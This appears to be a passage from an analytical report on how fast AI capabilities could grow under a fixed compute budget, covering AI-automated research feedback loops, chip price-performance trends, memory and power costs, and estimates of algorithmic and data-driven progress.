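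After three such rounds, a run would take just over two days, but shortening the runs this much would use up about a third of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale (our arithmetic). So the need to retrain slows the loop considerably but does not stop it, as long as efficiency keeps improving. Eth and Davidson likewise conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, got a similar result in 2026 when it added the leading company's training runs to its more detailed model. Its simulations then showed somewhat slower progress and fewer very fast accelerations.

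### Coding first, then research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, splits AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It describes three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

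Further gains in coding speed soon stop helping, because even an AI that writes code instantly has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Better taste still helps because it gets more value out of each experiment. The fastest simulations therefore depend on taste alone. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If it doesn't, progress can fade, and reaching superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks) requires more computing power.

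How fast research taste improves is by far the most important assumption at this point, and the forecasters have to estimate it partly by intuition. One of them writes in a comment published by the AI Futures Project that Daniel Kokotajlo sets this parameter at 3.0, while the commenter prefers 2.1. Using 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version, with nothing else changed, lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, has since raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 because of a forthcoming study by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

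In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. His version of the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised the odds mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A fixed budget would limit the benefit from at least some of that automation, since a company couldn't spend more to buy all the extra chips.

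The AI Futures Project's dates have moved earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. It used three methods instead of one, extrapolating company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) as well as time horizons, and all three gave similar dates.

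In a simple version of the uplift method, the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up beyond 1x doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. Getting from 2x to 20x then takes log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It takes 33 months from 1.2x, the upper figure from a METR study that METR thinks is biased downwards, and 13 months from 4x, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey (our arithmetic).

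The five-month doubling time is a compromise. Anthropic's surveys suggest a faster rise, from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the two figures are hard to compare because the first is a median among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is an average from a later survey.

The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thinks the model is overconfident. With his settings, it gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowers that to 60%. All these dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They also assume that companies keep adding computing power, so the dates would be too early for a budget that stopped growing before the automated coder arrived.

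### How much of the research AI does already

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. It has found no sustained twofold acceleration, though this does not rule out a smaller one.

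OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and decide what to research. The evidence for the claim comes from OpenAI itself. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would mean that newer models have improved little at the work that matters most for AI speeding up its own research.

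*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other evidence. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the growth may partly reflect how little OpenAI used AI for this before.

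These figures all point to faster AI research, but none measures how much faster it has become. Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a wider METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4x to 2x, well below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Epoch AI tried to avoid self-reports by having language models judge engineers' output in the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI considers the results suggestive of a speed-up but cannot show that AI caused it, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

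### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led from METR, try to work out from such evidence whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their simplest version, three numbers have to multiply to more than one:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods > 1

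The first number, r, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold gain in effective compute, or 15 points for every tenfold gain. A tenfold improvement in methods thus adds 15 points, and those 15 points must make research effort ten times as large to keep the pace from falling. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

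For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineering. If Anthropic's engineers have since become four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, especially since the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to grow almost twelvefold (our arithmetic).

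Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years could therefore understate the latest gain, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result is also less secure than the gap between the 9% gain and the 15% threshold suggests. The figure they use for algorithmic progress, 3x a year, covers only pre-training. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate of 10x a year for all of AI development. With that estimate, and research inputs still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But if Anthropic's engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% per point, below both thresholds (our arithmetic). Current data can't settle whether the loop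 is strong enough, though the more cautious reading of the productivity surveys suggests it is still too weak.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might accelerate only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" wherever AI is better at some kinds of research than others, which seems very likely. Suppose that half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Eliminating the first half would only double overall efficiency. Some processes are also close to their limits. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed.

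Abilities could also grow unevenly. Progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, may be enough to keep the loop going while the messier skills that most jobs require improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover ways of learning that help with everything else.

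### What feedback would do to a fixed budget

Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. A fixed annual budget breaks this loop because the extra revenue can't be spent on computing. The software loop can continue, and cheaper chips would strengthen it even without a larger budget.

The research-ideas equation shows by how much. Suppose AI does all the research, the developer always divides its computing the same way, and each year a dollar buys 1.49x as much computing power as the year before. We calculate that if r is below 1, effective compute eventually grows by a factor of 1.49^(1/(1−r)) a year. If research input grew only as fast as the supply of chips, with no help from better AI, the factor would be 1.49^(1+r), also by our calculation. Growth would take several years to settle at either rate.

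| Return r | Growth in effective compute without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x a year | 2.2x a year |
| 0.7 | 2.0x a year | 3.8x a year |
| 0.9 | 2.1x a year | 54x a year |
| 1 or more | 2.2x a year or more | keeps accelerating |

A loop that would fade on fixed hardware can therefore still make a large difference on a fixed budget. At r = 0.7, it roughly restores the 4x a year that Genewein and colleagues assumed for falling costs. The figure for r = 0.9 is too sensitive to use as a forecast, but it shows how little anyone can say about the long run without a precise estimate of r. Eth and Davidson's range for r, 0.5 to 2, includes every value in the table.

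Below the threshold, spending still matters, and feedback increases its effect. At r = 0.7, a given percentage increase in computing power adds about twice as much to effective compute in the long run as it would without feedback. If the budget stops growing, the developer loses that larger benefit.

Above the threshold, annual spending is a poor guide to when AI will reach a given level of ability. In the example with r = 3, all the doublings take about 82 days in total. A developer with twice as many chips would finish in half that time, so doubling the budget would save about six weeks. In Nesov's projection, which has no feedback, flat spending delays progress by decades.

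The budget would still affect how soon AI could take over the research. If spending levelled off after that point, AI's research on itself might already supply most of the progress. If it levelled off earlier, developers would have to reach that point with human researchers, whatever help their existing models could give, and slower growth in computing.

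## How much more computing the same money buys each year

A developer's stock of computing can keep growing under a fixed annual budget only because computing gets cheaper. Nesov assumed that a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year as the year before, and Genewein and colleagues assumed 1.5x. After ten years, a dollar would buy twice as much at the second rate as at the first.

### What Epoch AI measured

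The most direct estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the computing power a dollar buys grew 49% a year from early 2023 to late 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate is based on the chips people bought, not the best chip on the market. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the computing power of all units sold of 24 types of AI chip, then divided by their total cost in constant 2025 dollars. It defined a chip's computing power as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, and the 49% growth rate comes from an exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters.

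That growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most of the money went to a single Nvidia chip, the H100, whose price hardly fell. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which offered almost twice as much computing per dollar, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched. Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending by the last quarter of 2025 (our calculation from Epoch AI's table).

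The record therefore covers only one complete change of generation, which is little basis for a ten-year forecast. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise over two and three quarter years, or 1.40x a year. In the final quarter the average rose by less than 3%, since most buyers had already switched. A forecast that begins at the end of 2025 may therefore start just after one jump and before the next. Epoch AI's series ends too early to include Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which has since launched and brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

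Other estimates are lower. An older Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips (GPUs) used in machine learning, or 1.40x a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a lower figure for leading chips, about 1.3x a year. For that comparison, Epoch AI priced each chip together with its share of an eight-chip server. Epoch AI also found, in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5x a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, which implies that performance per dollar grew 1.25x a year.

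| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Gain over ten years (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | 1.49x (1.36x to 1.66x) | 54-fold (22 to 159) |
| Machine-learning GPUs, long run | 1.40x | 29-fold |
| Leading chips with their servers | about 1.3x | 14-fold |
| Whole AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.25x | 9-fold |

Computing per dollar grows more slowly in estimates that include more of the equipment around the chip. This suggests that the other equipment gets cheaper more slowly than the chip does, although the estimates also cover different years and measure performance in different ways.

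### Shorter numbers and a different mix of chips

Chips work faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI, they run on average about 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores (circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in AI) as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Designers have since moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. They can't keep shortening numbers for long, because halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit.

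Epoch AI's measure removes most of this effect. A chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long, but it does if its speed on the shorter numbers more than doubles. The GB300, a late Blackwell chip that accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025, scores about a third more per dollar than the GB200. Epoch AI lists the same 16-bit speed for both, so the gain presumably comes from work on shorter numbers. When we gave the GB300 the same score per dollar as the GB200 and refitted the curve, estimated growth fell from 49% to about 43% a year.

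A comparison over a longer period gives a similar answer. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. This makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of about 1.47x a year. On 16-bit numbers, the GB300 is 120 to 130 times as fast, which gives 1.4x a year (our arithmetic). Lower-precision number formats therefore explain most of the gap between the new estimate and the long-run rate.

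Those extra gains are useful only if developers can train models with such short numbers. Past formats took three to four years to spread (Epoch AI, *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, 2025). But a developer that moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations from the same H100, a gain that Epoch AI's score leaves out.

Average computing per dollar also depends on which chips are sold. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, made up about a tenth of spending in 2024 and gave only about a third as much computing per dollar as an H100. We calculate that it lowered the average by about 8% in the last quarter of 2024. Its sales had ended by the last quarter of 2025, which raised the average without any chip improving.

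Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. If more buyers switched to chips they design themselves, the average computing per dollar would rise, but they could make that saving only once.

### What $10 billion a year would buy

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year, all of it on AI chips, starting at late-2025 prices. An H100 cost about $26,000, so the money would buy 385,000 of them. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.3 times as much computing as a dollar spent on H100s, so the first year's purchase would be about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If price-performance improved 1.49x a year, the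 same $10 billion would buy 54 times as much computing ten years later, or about 48 million H100-equivalents.

What the company can use, though, is its whole stock of working chips. Let g be the yearly growth factor of its purchases, measured in computing power. If chips last five years, then

working stock ÷ latest year's purchase = 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + 1/g⁴

When the computing power bought each year grows 2.5x annually, as it recently has across the industry, older chips add little, and the total stock is only 1.65 times the latest purchase. Once spending is flat and the computing power bought grows 1.49x a year, older chips make up more of the stock, and the ratio settles at 2.63. Levelling off therefore gives a one-time gain of about 1.6x (2.63 / 1.65).

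| Years after spending levels off | Bought that year (million H100-equivalents) | Working stock (million) | Stock compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1x |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9x |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.2x |
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 5.1x |
| 5 | 6.6 | 17 | 12x |
| 10 | 48 | 127 | 86x |

The one-time gain raises the ten-year increase in computing from 54-fold to about 86-fold. At the long-run rate of 1.4x a year, the stock would grow 50-fold, and at the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval, it would grow 39-fold and 223-fold. The one-time gain falls to 1.4x if chips last three years and rises to 1.75x if they last eight.

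### Power, buildings and repairs

The $10 billion does not cover electricity, buildings, networking or repairs. Of these, repairs matter least for growth. If 5% of chips failed each year and the company did not replace them, its stock of computing power would eventually be about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been, but would grow just as fast (our calculation).

Power is a bigger problem, because chips' performance per dollar has risen faster than their performance per watt. Epoch AI found that the operations per second that training chips get from each watt rose 1.28x a year from 2010 to 2024. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a faster rate for the best chips. At these rates, the chips that $10 billion buys after ten years would draw 1.9 to 4.6 times as much power as those it buys in the first year. A company that spent the same amount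 on chips each year would therefore have to spend more each year on running them.

A budget that covers everything would therefore buy less computing. Servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre. If the same money buys 1.49x as much server computing each year, and the other 40% of the cost per unit of computing falls only as fast as the power each unit needs, the whole budget would buy 22 to 40 times as much computing after ten years instead of 54 times (our arithmetic). This estimate is rough because servers contain more than AI chips and the cost of a building does not depend only on power.

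### Cheaper chips or more chip research

If spending stopped growing, chip makers would have to compete harder for the same money, and they have plenty of room to cut prices. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares this Blackwell chip's production cost with its reported price of $30,000 to $40,000. These figures imply a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of about 80%. Nvidia has lower margins on the other equipment it sells, and it reported an overall gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

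A price equals the production cost divided by one minus the margin. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50% and its costs stayed the same, its prices would halve, which would help buyers as much as 1.7 years of progress at 1.49x a year. Even a margin of zero, which no company could sustain, would only cut prices to a quarter of their current level, equivalent to about three and a half years of progress.

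So far Nvidia's margin has held up. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects it to fall to 71–72% next quarter, because components cost more and Nvidia is honouring the prices in its existing orders. It then plans to bring the margin back to 72–73% with new prices. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against chips that its customers design themselves, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, avoided a direct answer. Demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia has little reason to cut prices yet, but flat spending could give it one.

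Chipmakers' profits pay for research, and research budgets have grown with sales. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion a quarter. If flat sales meant flat research budgets, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, chips would improve more slowly every year.

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for AI methods gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose it also describes chip research, with λ = 1. Let research spending grow at a steady logarithmic rate n until it freezes, and let price-performance grow at g = ln 1.49 until then. After T years of frozen research, performance per dollar has risen by a factor of

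(1 + nT)^(g/n)

If research budgets had been growing 10% a year, the gain over ten years would be about 16-fold instead of 54-fold, and if they had been growing 20% a year, about 10-fold (our calculations). We chose these growth rates as examples. A smaller λ would reduce the slowdown.

We think a complete freeze is unlikely, partly because Nvidia could afford much more research without selling more chips. With flat revenue and an unchanged gross margin, we calculate that it could raise its operating expenses 57% a year for about five years before they used up its profit. It could not use the same profit to halve its prices, so a forecast should not count the full benefit of both more research and lower prices.

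The other reason is that AI pays for only part of the chip industry's research. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's output of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025. The companies that manufacture these dies also earn money from phones, personal computers and other products, so they would still have reason to improve their processes if AI spending went flat. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, so research on those parts depends much more on AI.

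### Memory prices are rising now

Memory is already making AI hardware more expensive. Its share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most of the price surge came after that. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. If so, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

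TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total capital spending will rise 50% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else would fall by about 9% that year (our arithmetic). TrendForce is a market researcher and made these forecasts during a price surge, so we would not put much weight on the exact shares. Still, they show how spending could grow quickly while computing power grows much less.

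The effect on the price of an AI chip is easier to estimate. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which costs $2,900, or about $1.90 per gigabit. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM4, the next generation of this memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the same amount of memory would add $1,700 to $5,500 to the cost of making the chip. If Nvidia passed on only the added cost, a $35,000 chip would cost 5% to 16% more. If it kept its percentage margin, the price would rise 27% to 87%, which would cancel between seven months and about a year and a half of progress at 1.49x a year (our calculations). Nvidia plans to restore its margin to 72–73%, which suggests that an increase in the higher range is more likely.

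Chip designers can respond by using less memory per chip. *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Nvidia is considering memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for a coming chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same memory supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Epoch AI's score counts only operations, so it would not reflect the reduced memory, although models that need a lot of memory would run worse.

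All this makes 1.49x look optimistic for 2026 and 2027, but less so for the whole decade. TrendForce expects the rise in general-purpose DRAM prices to slow from 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 to 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Long-term contracts already cap prices for nearly half of purchases, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Rapid growth in AI spending caused much of the shortage, so flat spending would probably help end it. Memory might then get cheaper for several years, although manufacturers would also have less reason to build new factories.

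Power shortages would probably ease too. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit the growth of training runs first, followed by chip production. On a flat chip budget, the power needs of each year's purchase would grow by at most about 16% a year (1.49 ÷ 1.28). That is within the 10–30% a year that Epoch AI thought total US data-centre capacity could grow, so power seems more likely to raise costs than to prevent expansion, at least where companies can get grid connections.

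### How far chips can still improve

Lower margins and easier memory supply would affect prices for a few years, but physical limits could slow progress permanently. The Blackwell generation gives some reason for concern. The B200 joins two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, while the H100 has one die of about that size. We calculate from Epoch AI's figures that each Blackwell die is only about 10% to 25% faster than the H100's at 16-bit precision, so most of the gain at that precision came from putting more silicon in each package.

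The two logic dies in Nvidia's B200 account for only about $900 of its $6,400 cost, so even if transistors stopped shrinking, designers could add more dies for a while without raising the price much. But every extra die also needs electricity and cooling, and usually more memory, so energy efficiency may become the tighter limit.

Physics leaves a lot of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. At its peak efficiency, an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much (our calculation). No silicon chip will get close to the theoretical minimum, because each operation switches many transistors and moves data along wires. The practical limit is far higher, and we can't infer it from past trends. For recent efficiency trends to continue for ten years, chips would have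 to do 12 to 29 times as much work per joule as they do now.

We do not know whether silicon can improve that much, so a forecast should allow for a slowdown partway through the decade. If price-performance rose 1.49x a year for five years and 1.2x a year for the next five, the same money would buy about 18 times as much computing after ten years, instead of the 54 times it would buy if the faster rate continued. Halving Nvidia's prices would not make up the difference.

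## Whether methods keep improving when computing stops growing

Under a fixed annual budget, cheaper chips would give a developer perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before. Any faster growth in effective compute has to come from better methods, and estimates of how quickly methods improve vary much more. Ten years of improvement at 3x a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues used, would make each operation about 59,000 times as effective, compared with 14 times at 1.3x a year, one of the lowest published estimates (our arithmetic). All the estimates come from years when computing was growing fast, so some of the improvement may have depended on that growth.

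### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers compare models from different years and work out how much of the improvement extra compute cannot explain.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its training data D, and let both count for more each year:

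N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a base year, and a and b are growth rates. If a were 0.2, a model would perform as well as a model 22% larger from a year earlier. Fitting the formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 showed that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year.

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly untrue. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the time-horizon model described earlier, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, reports this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepts that it may be devastating.

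Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another route. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability scale, which Epoch AI later rescaled to make the ECI. They then assumed

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, since those share their methods and data. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

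The estimate depends heavily on k. It is 4x or 5x a year when k is based on the first two Llama generations, but 20x when k is based on Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to drop it.

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and about 0.3 of that would have come from better methods even if training compute had stayed the same. On this estimate, freezing training compute would slow progress by a little under half, provided that methods kept improving at the same rate.

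### Catching up with the frontier

Estimates are much higher when researchers measure how fast the compute needed to match earlier models falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a series of scores on a combined benchmark and found the least training compute any model had used to reach each one. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall in that amount was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

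Some of his lines are based on only two or three models, and the slopes for individual scores range from 2x to 30,000x a year. Ho gives an even more extreme example of this method's results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

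A critic commenting on Scher's post suspected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. Scher removed both models and still got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the figures overstated real progress, because newer models were better tuned to the tests and used more compute when answering. Even so, the critic expected the training compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, which was similar to Scher's forecast of about 20-fold.

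Catching up can be much faster than leading because followers can learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to provide, which helps explain the fall in inference prices, but it does not give the leading developer a way to build a better model than the one it already has. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would soon have fewer models better than their own to imitate.

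Published summaries do not always separate the two kinds of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x, with Scher's figures at the top. The catch-up rates are too high for estimating how good the best models would become on a fixed budget.

### Better algorithms or better data

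These estimates may also count better training data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured progress comes from better data. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3 performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2, though their designs are almost the same. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to text chosen or written for the tasks they care about. They pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of popular websites in which AI agents can practise. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

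Millidge offered no measurements, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) carried out a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy tests, six years of better data raised scores as much as using 12 times as much compute would have, while six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much.

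Using the newest recipe and data together gave a gain of 1.57x a year. That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold from multiplying their separate gains (our arithmetic).

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. They also think that much of the benefit of better recipes came from keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which the experiment could not measure. They did not test synthetic data, text written by experts or reinforcement learning, which account for much of the recent progress.

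If methods improve mainly because of better data, a fixed computing budget might slow that improvement less than expected. A company could keep paying more experts to write training material without buying more chips. But most of the data gains in this experiment came from filtering the same web crawl more carefully, and filtering a fixed body of text can help only so much. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow AI-driven research but not stop it from accelerating.

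### Improvements that need large models

Some better methods help large models much more than small ones. On a fixed budget, developers would gain less from these methods because their models would grow more slowly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as a pre-2017 design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

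They found the missing progress by training models of several sizes. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The newer one was the Transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. To reach an easy target, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and for a harder target it needed 29 times less. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues got these gains:

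| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352x |
| Chinchilla's balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Other improvements | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold.

Anyone forecasting progress under a fixed budget will count some of the benefit of scale twice if they apply the historical rate of algorithmic progress to a scaling law fitted to Transformers. Suppose developers keep training Transformers of the same design with 4.1x more compute each year. The models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an earlier Transformer, because only the amount of compute has changed. If compute grew only 1.49x a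 year, the apparent gain over the LSTM would be about 15% a year (our arithmetic).

The evidence for such large effects comes from very small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic, since it covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM at larger sizes. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it is a better guide to past progress than to the next decade.

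Newer methods may depend less on scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether a given increase in compute has raised benchmark scores more since late 2022 than it did before. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. Ho writes in his Epoch AI article that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

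In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which show little benefit or even do harm until models are large. Josephson's team tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together had the same effect as about 3.5 times as much compute. The team classed the Transformer as compute-dependent, and published work gave its gain at large scale as 10 to 50 times. Because the team tested at only one size, its classification relies largely on other people's results.

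A researcher with a small cluster may abandon an important idea because it shows no benefit in a small test. The opposite mistake is also common. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones.

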